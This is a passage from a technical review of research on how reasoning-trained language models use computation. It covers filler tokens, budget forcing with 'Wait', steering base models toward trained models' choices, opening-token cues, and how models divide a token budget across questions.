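Filler tokens provided about 90% of the benefit of written reasoning on the task designed for them, but only 13% for Opus 4.5 on competition problems. The share in the last row appears to be about 18%, although the figure for written reasoning comes from a different model.

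These comparisons use unequal amounts of compute, since Opus 4.5 could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning on the competition problems and received far less filler. But more filler would probably not close the gap, because Brauer and colleagues found that the gains level off and eventually decline as filler gets longer. Parallel computation therefore seems to explain only a small part of what recent models gain from reasoning on ordinary problems.

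### Longer answers that follow the same plan

A model's solutions to the same question can also vary in length without filler. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (June 2026), Wang and Reid used this variation to separate length from content. They sampled many solutions from each of 25 models and paired a shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long. They kept a pair only if a language model judged that both solutions followed the same plan.

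Matching the plans matters because models tend to write more when they are struggling. Without it, longer solutions look harmful. With it, the difference in accuracy on MATH-500 nearly disappeared:

| Models | Longer minus shorter, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | +1.9 | +1.0 to +2.7 |
| Thirteen other reasoning models | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
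| Five models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.3 |

A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results for both groups of reasoning models. On the easier GSM8K problems, some models without reasoning training did gain up to 7.9 points from length.

Wang and Reid also found that the longer solutions restated or elaborated steps no more often when they won than when they lost. The longer solutions did check results more often when they won, both for the models trained on R1's output and for the other reasoning models. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the checks at random. The experiment shows that writing more within one approach rarely helps. But matching the plans excludes most changes of approach, which are among the choices the agency explanation emphasises, so the experiment cannot measure how much a better approach would help.

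### Padding a correct solution

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct solutions to GSM8K problems at several lengths. They then gave six models each question with one version of its solution, cut off before the last step, and asked for the answer. The shortest version, which averaged 19 words, raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering immediately, depending on the model.

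To test length alone, the researchers padded the short version with fluent text that contained no reasoning, bringing it to about 119 words. They compared this with a fuller solution of about 139 words:

| Model | Padded minus short version, in points | Fuller solution minus padded version, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
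| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

On average, the padding added 0.2 points and the fuller solution added a further 9.5. The small difference in length can hardly explain the larger gain, since 100 words of padding had almost no effect. Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 5 to 20 points, so the models were using the content. But all six models were given the solutions and didn't have to find the right steps themselves. The result therefore shows that good steps help, but not how well a model chooses them.

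A third set of tests covered eight benchmarks and four models. Wang and Reid rewrote the models' own reasoning in short and long forms and hid the numbers so that a model could not copy the answer. They used two methods to check that the short and long forms had the same content, although one method worked only on the 20 combinations of benchmark and model that involved calculation. The longer form did better by at least one method in 25 of the 32 combinations.

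That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance would produce about 21 if length had no effect and the two methods were independent. Typical gains were between 1 and 4 points, but some results were large and went in opposite directions. On a puzzle about flipping coins, the longer form raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points and lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's by 21.

### Appending "Wait"

The loop mentioned earlier, which appends "Wait" whenever a model tries to stop, also adds tokens by a fixed rule. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as budget forcing, which can also shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it early. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait" was appended, it reread the question, counted again and found three.

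Like filler tokens, the word that budget forcing adds is the same for every problem. But the model writes what comes next, so those new tokens depend on the problem and add serial depth. The model no longer chooses when to stop, but it still chooses its next step.

Muennighoff and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They trained it to imitate 1,000 solutions from a Google reasoning model, without any reinforcement learning, and then applied budget forcing:

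| Model and procedure | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After imitation training | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With "Wait" added | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The three AIME scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 solved problems. Imitation training added seven and "Wait" added two. The model attempted each problem only once, so the two extra successes could easily be luck. Accuracy stopped improving after about six extensions, and suppressing the end marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

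Muennighoff and colleagues also tried voting over up to 64 samples from the original model, but this still performed worse than the trained model. They took this as evidence that serial computation works better than parallel computation. However, the two models had different weights, so the gap also includes whatever the trained model learned from the 1,000 solutions.

### When "Wait" stops helping

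Later tests showed that the same rule can lower accuracy. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's output. With more forced continuations, the average reasoning length grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell steadily. The paper attributes the drop to the extra tokens often overwriting useful partial work instead of extending it.

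The contrast may be partly due to how much each model wrote before forcing, since a model that stops early has more left to try. Even with "Wait" added, the model in *s1* averaged only 7,320 tokens on AIME, less than half of what the smaller model wrote before any forcing. The two models also differ greatly in size, and a small model may be worse at recognising which of its answers to keep.

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides a closer comparison because it tested different training methods on the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One method, STaR, trains a model on its own successful attempts. The paper's new method also rewards stretches of reasoning that make a right answer more likely. The researchers then forced each model to continue up to eight times, rotating phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to avoid loops. The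 model trained with the new method did best with two, four and six continuations and dipped at eight. The STaR model got worse throughout. The same rule for adding tokens thus had different effects after different training, which is hard to explain by the amount of computation alone.

*Continually self-improving AI* raises the question of whether reinforcement learning makes models better at using such forced extensions. The evidence so far is mixed. In the same comparison of training methods, three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including one trained with reinforcement learning under the new method, responded to forcing in much the same way. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that adding "Wait" did not restore the ability to use a long budget in a model that had trained under a token cap.

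*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the word "Wait" with a special token whose effect the model learns through reinforcement learning. The script still controls when the token appears, but training shapes how the model responds to it.

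## Giving a base model the trained model's choices

Appending "Wait" makes a model compute more without letting it choose whether to. Other researchers have tried roughly the reverse, leaving a base model's weights unchanged and supplying some of the trained model's decisions as the base model generates text. If this recovers most of the trained model's advantage, the base model could probably already carry out the necessary steps and mainly failed to choose well among them. If it recovers little, training may also have changed the steps themselves.

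The usual measure is the share of the gap that the mixed system recovers:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{mixed}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where *A* is accuracy. If the base model scores 40%, the trained model 80% and the mixed system 70%, the recovered share is 75%. This number means little if the trained model supplies too much. A trained model that dictated the whole solution would bring the share to 100%, whatever the base model could do. How much information passes between the models therefore matters as much as the share itself.

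### Steering toward a kind of step

Each layer of a network turns a token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a researcher adds to the activations to make some behaviour more likely. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built steering vectors for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They made the one for backtracking by averaging the activations around sentences where the model abandons its approach, then subtracting the overall average. Adding this vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. Other vectors did the same for expressing uncertainty and testing examples.

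In a follow-up, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues applied the idea to base models. They first sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as splitting up a problem or performing a calculation. For the sorting, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a few components.

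They then ran the trained model's solutions through the base model and noted where the base model preferred a different next token. For each kind of step, they learned one vector that made the trained model's token more likely at those points.

To solve a new problem, both models read the same unfinished text. Where they prefer the same next token, the program writes it. Where they differ, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activations and picks a kind of step *c*. The program then changes the base model's activations *h* to

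$$h' = h + \alpha(h,c)\,v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the vector for that kind of step and α is a strength set by another small network. The base model then writes the token. The trained model thus decides when to intervene and toward which kind of step, but not which word to write.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, but the recovered share is an average over MATH-500 and two other tests. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The R1-Distill models were trained to imitate R1, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

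| Base model and trained version | Base | Steered | Trained | Average share recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 81% | 5–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 62% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 68% | 12% |
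| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1-Distill | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | −2% | 12–16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Distill | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | −3% | 13–18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Distill | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 19% | 13–15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 20% | 23–24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 20% | 22–29% |

On average, steering recovered 76% of the gap for the models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11% for the distilled models, but that average appears to include QwQ-32B, since the four R1-Distill models alone average 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model could already perform, while imitating another model teaches new steps. But they acknowledge that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what the distilled models learned.

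### Random timing and random steps

Venhoff and colleagues checked whether the choices matter by replacing parts of the system with random ones for two of the models trained by reinforcement learning. The shares are averages over two tests.

| Version of the system | Share recovered, 1.5B and 32B models |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 77% for both |
| Random kind of step at the chosen positions | 20–28% |
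| Chosen kinds of step at random positions | −8% and 28% |
| Random vectors | −28% and −13% |

Steering at random times, which works much like a yoked control, removed most of the benefit. But a random position may fall in the middle of a number, where steering does damage. With random timing, the smaller model scored lower than it did without steering, so some of the loss probably comes from this damage. Shuffling the interventions only among positions where the two models disagree would test timing more cleanly.

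The gap may also overstate what training added. The base models received only the question, between "Q:" and "A:", while the trained models also received an instruction to reason step by step. On MATH-500, the unsteered 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the bare prompt lowered its score. Steering may therefore recover points that a better prompt would also have recovered.

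Many of the supplied decisions were also routine. Calculations were the most common kind of step for the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model on MATH-500, at 37% of steered positions. But some solutions do show a change of direction. One problem, which the unsteered model got wrong, asks for the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| when |*ax*² + *bx* + *c*| never exceeds 1 for *x* between 0 and 1. The steered model first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1 and reached the right answer, 17.

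### Borrowing single tokens

Akgül and colleagues found that the base and trained models' top token choices differ at only 1–4% of positions. When they replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at each of those positions, the mixed system scored exactly as well as the trained model. Random replacements did not improve on the base model's score.

Because both models always took their top token, correcting every disagreement was guaranteed to reproduce the trained model's answer word for word. The finding is that this took few corrections.

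*Sparse but Critical* (2026) made the test more informative by limiting the number of replacements. Its main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had only been pretrained and solved 8% of AIME 2024. About 38 replacements per answer raised accuracy above 25%, the level of a version from SimpleRL-Zoo. A stronger version, trained with the reinforcement learning method DAPO, scored about 45%, and matching it took about 280 replacements. In the reverse experiment, 29 tokens from the base model erased the SimpleRL version's whole gain, although most of them looked reasonable to a human reader.

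Accuracy rose steadily as the limit on replacements increased, with no sharp threshold, so the useful decisions in these models were spread throughout the answer.

However, borrowed tokens can carry much more than a decision about what to do next. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a base model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 8% of its tokens from a reasoning model with 8 billion. It recovered most of the larger model's ability and outperformed the post-trained version of itself. The small model probably couldn't have done all of this alone, so recovery through borrowed tokens doesn't show that a base model already had the skill. Steering vectors give a stricter test because choosing among 15 kinds of step conveys at most about 4 bits of information, while choosing among 100,000 tokens can convey nearly 17.

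### Two opening tokens

The smallest intervention, which requires no trained model, is to fix the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. Their main model, Olmo-3-7B, is a base model, but its training included synthetic reasoning traces, which are long solutions generated by other models.

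They first noticed that 50% of its correct answers on MATH-500 opened with a period and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. The period completes the last sentence of the prompt. The next token after the blank line was usually "Okay".

The opening of an answer can affect whether Olmo reasons through a question and gets it right. One question asks how many students a school has if 834 of them, or two-thirds, take music. When the answer opened with a line break and "Answer", Olmo wrote 1002 and stopped after five tokens. When it opened with a blank line and "Okay", Olmo reasoned for 335 tokens and gave the right answer, 1251.

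To find good openings, or cues, Wang and colleagues took 30 training problems and listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to write. They sampled 16 answers per problem after each opening and chose the cue

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{30}\sum_{x} H\big(\hat p_c(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where *H* is the entropy of the sampled answers to problem *x*. Entropy is zero if all sixteen answers agree and one bit if they split evenly between two. The search uses agreement as a stand-in for accuracy and needs no answer key. In a wider test of 500 openings, the chosen cue came within 1.1 points of the best.

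The model then got the same cue on every problem. The table compares its results with those of a version that Olmo's developers trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Test | Base model | With the cue | Trained version | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% | over 100% |
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | over 100% |
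| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% | over 100% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

The cue matched or beat reinforcement learning on the easier tests but recovered only about half of its gain on AIME 2024. Qwen3-14B was an exception, scoring 30.0% on AIME 2024 with the cue "Alright," while the trained version scored 26.6%. But Wang and colleagues trained that version themselves for only 300 steps on MATH problems, which are easier than AIME, so there may have been a smaller gain for the cue to recover.

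### Where reinforcement learning changes the answer

The chance that a model writes opening *c* followed by continuation *y* is

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c),$$

so training can raise accuracy by making a good opening more likely, by improving what follows, or both. Wang and colleagues compared the token probabilities of base and trained models on the same text. The difference was largest at the first two positions and small afterwards. During training, the probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen3-14B.

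They also had one model write the opening, up to and including the two tokens after the first blank line, and another model continue it.

| Who wrote the opening | Who continued | MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% | 4,625 |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% | 8,380 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% | 9,408 |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% | 6,831 |

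When the base model continued from the trained model's opening, it did at least as well as the trained model and used fewer tokens. For this model and test, that is strong evidence that the whole gain came from how answers begin. The second row is weaker evidence, because the base model may have written a final answer before its first blank line, which would leave little for the trained model to improve.

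Training also seems to have tied the opening to a particular prompt. With a prompt not used in training, the trained Olmo model scored 52.8% on MATH-500, and adding the cue raised this to 77.5%. With the training prompt, adding the cue made almost no difference.

Making the opening more likely does not require reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues edited one weight matrix in the last layer so that the base model would usually write the cue by itself. This produced nearly the same accuracy as supplying the cue.

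### The cue at equal length

The cue also makes answers longer, so it could help simply by adding computation. Average length on MATH-500 rose from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Much of both averages comes from the 12–16% of answers that ran to the limit of 31,744 tokens. Without those answers, the averages would be roughly 1,100 and 1,900 tokens.

Length alone does not explain the gain. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as the cue's and still scored below the plain base model. Wang and colleagues also cut all responses off at the same number of tokens and counted one as correct only if its answer appeared before the cut. This scoring favours short responses, yet the cue was ahead from 1,000 tokens onward. The cue reached the trained model's accuracy with about half as many tokens.

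They then compared one answer that began with the cue to a vote over several ordinary answers from the same base model:

| Base model | Votes needed to match one answer with the cue | Tokens, relative to that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 4 | 3.6 times |
| Olmo-3-7B | 9 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 18 | 8.7 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 12 times |

With enough computation, voting reached the same score on MATH-500. But at equal tokens, the text the model wrote after the cue was much more useful than a set of its usual answers. This counts against the compute explanation, although the cue involves no choice about the problem.

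### How "Okay" became a cue

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in mid-training, the last part of Olmo's base training. To test whether this is why the word has an effect, Wang and colleagues repeated a short version of mid-training with every "okay" changed to "chicken". After the edit, opening an answer with a blank line and "Chicken" gave 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4% without the edit. "Okay" gave 38.3%. With the full amount of mid-training, "Chicken" reached 76.9%.

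They then replaced "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. Accuracy after "Okay" fell to 0.2%, because the model often wrote a new question instead of solving the one it was given. The word therefore works through its association with a type of document, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to start a document of that type.

The cue also has to come early. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave an accuracy of about 70%. Inserting it at the start of any of the next four gave 23–30%, below the 38% without it. By then, the model was usually already answering in another style, and adding "Okay" did not change that.

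### A single switch or continuing control

The steering experiments suggest that the trained model's advantage comes from decisions throughout the answer, while the cue experiments suggest that the base model needs help only at the start. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured both effects on the same 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained from it by reinforcement learning.

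Every answer from their mixed system began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. They could therefore give the base model that word alone, then add the trained model's later choices. As in the other token experiments, these came at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differ.

| What the base model receives | Accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 0% |
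| "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| "Alright", then its own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| "Alright", then the trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 91% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 100% |

Taking the top token instead of drawing one at random could help regardless of which token it is. The third row measures this effect alone, which was 1.5 points. Using the trained model's choices at the same positions added another 3.7 points, about 40% of the total gain.

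So on these harder problems, later choices mattered more than the opening. The opening's share is uncertain because supplying "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" recovered only 17%, and the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs.

This result is compatible with the small differences that Wang and colleagues measured after the opening. Even if two models prefer different tokens at only one position in 25, they differ at about 240 positions in a 6,000-token answer. The base model may reach the right answer on MATH-500 whichever way most of those choices go, while more of them may affect the answer on AIME.

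Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a script could make the later choices. The trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer, and the base model 0.3 times. A rule that inserted the word when a section heading followed a formula cut accuracy to 4.5%. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. Accuracy under that rule was 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Inserting "Wait" about as often as the trained model writes it is therefore not enough. These rules were crude, and a better one might do less harm, but the result suggests that the word helps only in the right places.

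Some of the gain from the later choices may come from writing longer answers or from ability carried by the borrowed tokens, rather than from better decisions about what to do next. The mixed system wrote 6,217 tokens per answer, nearly twice as many as the base model. In a sample of newly solved problems, only 2.6% of the replacements were openings, pauses or similar markers, and three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

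### Are imitated habits a policy?

After "Okay", the base model follows a policy in the narrow sense of a rule for picking the next token, although it learned that rule by predicting text and not from rewards. The agency explanation requires a more specific kind of rule, one that responds usefully to what the model has found so far in its chain of thought.

The evidence on this is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found checking phrases in 97% of Olmo's answers after "Okay" and in only 5% after "To". Phrases this common could be a routine the model performs whether or not anything has gone wrong, but they could also come at well-chosen moments, as they probably did in many of the solutions the model learned from. A yoked control that moved the checks to times recorded on other problems could distinguish these possibilities.

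If the habits do respond to the problem, the agency explanation is right about why long chains use tokens better than voting does, but wrong about why these trained models outperform their base models on the easier tests. Both have the habits, and reinforcement learning mostly makes the model start using them. The same opening works on every problem, so that part of the gain doesn't come from choosing computation to suit the problem.

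This account also fits the difference between the RL-trained and distilled models in the steering experiments. Imitating R1's solutions may give a model habits that its base model lacked, and steering the base model cannot elicit those habits. Olmo's base training included similar material, so a cue could elicit the habits from its base model.

### Other models and longer training

The cue's effect depends heavily on the base model. Wang and colleagues found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt used for Olmo, it scored at most 2% on MATH-500 whatever the opening, mostly because it gave no answer that the grading program could read. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7%, and opening with "Okay" lowered this to 15.3%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote out solutions without a cue, and the best openings added only two or three points.

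Nearly all the evidence for a switch or for borrowed decisions comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning. The tasks were mostly mathematics, and Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer. Matching the DAPO model took more replacements, which suggests that with longer or stronger training, more of the gain may depend on later decisions.

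Training in several stages can also raise a model's accuracy well above what the base model reaches with a cue. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model that Olmo's developers built from the same base, scored about 96% on MATH-500 with or without the cue, compared with 78% for the base model with the cue.

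## Do reasoning models decide well how much to compute?

The experiments with cues and borrowed tokens concern which step a model takes next. A learned policy also determines when the model stops, and therefore how much computation each problem gets. If reasoning models score higher because they have learned to control their computation, they should use it where it improves their answers. Researchers can test this by giving a model several problems and a single token budget to divide among them.

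### One token budget for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions. In the prompt, they listed every question with its point value, stated one token budget for the whole exam and asked the model to get the highest total score. The model could work on the questions in any order, skip some and return to them. It wrote a single chain of thought within the budget, then gave its answers in a separate turn that did not count toward the budget.

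The researchers split each chain at the labels "Q1", "Q2" and so on to count the tokens spent on each question. They considered a question attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in more than one place.

Position, difficulty and value can easily be confused. If harder questions happen to come early in an exam, for example, a model that works longest on hard questions will seem to favour early ones. Fan and colleagues therefore shuffled the questions, made each worth ten points and removed any remaining overlap with a partial correlation,

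$$\rho_{t,\pi|d} = \frac{\rho_{t,\pi} - \rho_{t,d}\,\rho_{\pi,d}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{t,d}^2)(1-\rho_{\pi,d}^2)}},$$

where *t* is the effort spent on a question, π its position and *d* its difficulty. Each ρ on the right compares two rankings, with +1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. To test the effect of value, they gave each question a random value from 1 to 15 points, unrelated to its difficulty or position, so an ordinary correlation was enough.

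| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving order and position | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Effort and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions attempted, five open models | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order of the prompt and ran out of tokens before the end. Point values made almost no difference. From the falling correlation between tokens spent and difficulty, Fan and colleagues infer that models keep going once they are working on a hard question but do not set tokens aside for hard questions in advance. However, the correlation may have fallen partly because about half the questions in the longest exams received no tokens at all, whatever their difficulty.

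To test whether the models chose good questions, the researchers had each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then ranked the questions by points per token. In ten-question exams, the models' choices matched the top-ranked questions no more often than random choices would. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when it attempted them separately.

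Asking the models to plan their computation raised the share of questions that the open models attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. It barely changed the order in which they worked on the questions, and the effort they put into each question matched its point value even less closely than before.

### When working in order is costly

In the earlier example, half of 100 problems needed one unit of computation and half needed four, so a budget of 250 units was enough to finish them all. When the budget is tighter, finishing each problem in turn can lower the score. Suppose an exam has five questions of each kind and a budget of only 10 units.

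| Rule | Questions solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Work in a random order, finishing each question | 3.8 on average |
| Equal split | 5 |
| Cheapest questions first | 6 |

Working in order is therefore ideal with a large budget but worse than an equal split with a small one. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the exams, where questions share one budget, with solving each question separately on an equal share. Scores on the exams were 2.6 points higher with five questions, 0.4 lower with ten and 5.0 lower with twenty. Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with one another, so allocation does not explain all of the loss on long exams.

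Another test made the easiest questions worth the most. When these came first, working in order was nearly the best strategy. When the hardest and least valuable questions came first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely followed the printed order and lost 16 to 19 points on average. The open models lost little or nothing, and Qwen3-32B tended to start with the later, more valuable questions.

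The exam is also an unfamiliar task. Ordinary RLVR rewards one problem at a time, and the model isn't shown how many tokens it has used during the exam. Training on shared budgets may help. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains a small model to solve or skip each question under a token cap shared across questions, though the questions always come in a fixed order.

### Effort on a single question

Models adjust their effort much better when they see one problem at a time. DeepSeek-R1 spent more than twice as many tokens on the hardest competition problems as on the simpler ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it averaged 1,930 tokens on the school-level problems of GSM8K and 12,266 on AIME. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that released models stopped well short of their token limit at a medium reasoning setting, using only 7% to 20% of the available tokens.

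This need not involve judging difficulty, since a script that stops at the first accepted answer does the same. A better test of a model's stopping policy is whether the last tokens before it stops are worth the computation they use.

*First Try Matters* (2025) found that the reasoning after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirms that answer. Stopping at the first candidate reduced the average length on five mathematics tests from 15,125 tokens to 10,601 and accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later tokens added about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy per thousand. Whether that is too much thinking depends on how heavily each token is penalized, and plain RLVR applies no such penalty.

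### Abandoning correct answers

Further reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts*, the April 2026 study in which accuracy on AIME peaked at 12,000 tokens, also tracked individual answers as the budget grew. In one case, the model found the correct count of 220 within 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 its reasoning included a claim that it had overcounted, and it had changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 changes from right to wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it made an error while trying another method, and in the remaining 10, the text had become repetitive or unfocused.

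How often this happens is much less clear. The study reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, changes from right to wrong outnumber changes from wrong to right. From 8,000 tokens onward, it counts 61 losses and 43 gains. On 60 problems, a net loss of 18 would lower accuracy by 30 points, yet the reported accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9% over the same range. The 7,000-token figure is therefore unreliable. Accuracy did fall after 12,000 tokens, but only by 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

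The experiment also relied on appending "Wait" to force longer reasoning, so some of the harm may come from overriding a model's good decision to stop. As a check, the researchers looked at chains that grew long without forcing. Accuracy was 71.9% for chains under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. But the long chains came mostly from harder problems, so we can't conclude from this comparison that length caused the errors.

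The best length did vary with difficulty. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

### Adaptive voting without training

A simple rule can adjust computation to the problem without any learning. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced adaptive self-consistency, a form of majority voting that stops when the leading answer seems safe. After each sample, a program compares the count *v*₁ of the most common answer with the count *v*₂ of the runner-up. If the two were equally likely at the outset, the probability that the leader is really the more common one is

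$$P = 1 - \frac{\int_0^{1/2} x^{v_1}(1-x)^{v_2}\,dx}{\int_0^{1} x^{v_1}(1-x)^{v_2}\,dx}.$$

Sampling stops when *P* exceeds 0.95 or after 40 samples. It stops after four samples if all four answers are identical, which gives a *P* of 0.969. If one answer disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes.

On mathematics problems, the rule used 13.8 samples on average instead of 40, and accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 73.1%. Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the rule with ordinary voting when both used the same number of samples on average. At ten samples per question, the rule scored about 3 points higher on GSM8K, and its largest lead on any of their datasets was 5 points. A rule that stopped at random did worst of the six they tried, so the gain comes from using the answers to decide when to stop, not from varying the number of samples.

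The rule keeps sampling when no answer takes the lead. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added the option of giving up when the remaining budget is unlikely to settle the vote. On GSM8K, its rule used 22.3% fewer samples than always drawing eight, but it left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. Neither rule can detect a wrong answer that many samples share, because both measure only agreement.

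Agreement is a much worse signal within a single chain of thought. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that repeatedly asks a model for its current answer and stops after three matching replies in a row. The rule saved 88.6% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 52.8 points. Requiring eight matching replies still lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. Successive replies are not independent because they share the same unfinished reasoning. DEER, a rule that uses the model's confidence instead, saved tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

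### A model that picks its own mode

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to begin every answer by choosing a mode. "NoThink" means answering as quickly as possible, "Short" means brief reasoning and "Long" means reasoning without a special limit. A correct answer of *L* tokens earns

$$r = b\,\gamma^{L},$$

where the starting reward *b* is 1.3, 1.2 or 1.0 for the three modes. The factor γ makes the reward shrink with length in the first two modes but not in Long. NoThink therefore pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short up to about 3,000 and Long beyond that. An answer that exceeds its mode's cap during training counts as wrong. A further adjustment discourages the model from using one mode for everything.

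On MATH-500, mean length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.782. The model chose NoThink most often on the easiest problems and Long most often on the hardest, although it was not given the difficulty ratings during training.

Saving tokens is not enough to show good choices, because a shorter limit for every problem would also save them. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore trained three more versions, each restricted to one mode:

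| Version | MATH-500 | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoThink only | 66.8% | 1,096 | 75.7% | 336 |
| Short only | 72.7% | 2,030 | 75.6% | 440 |
| Long only | 80.2% | 4,507 | 83.7% | 1,665 |
| Chooses its mode | 78.2% | 2,811 | 78.1% | 459 |

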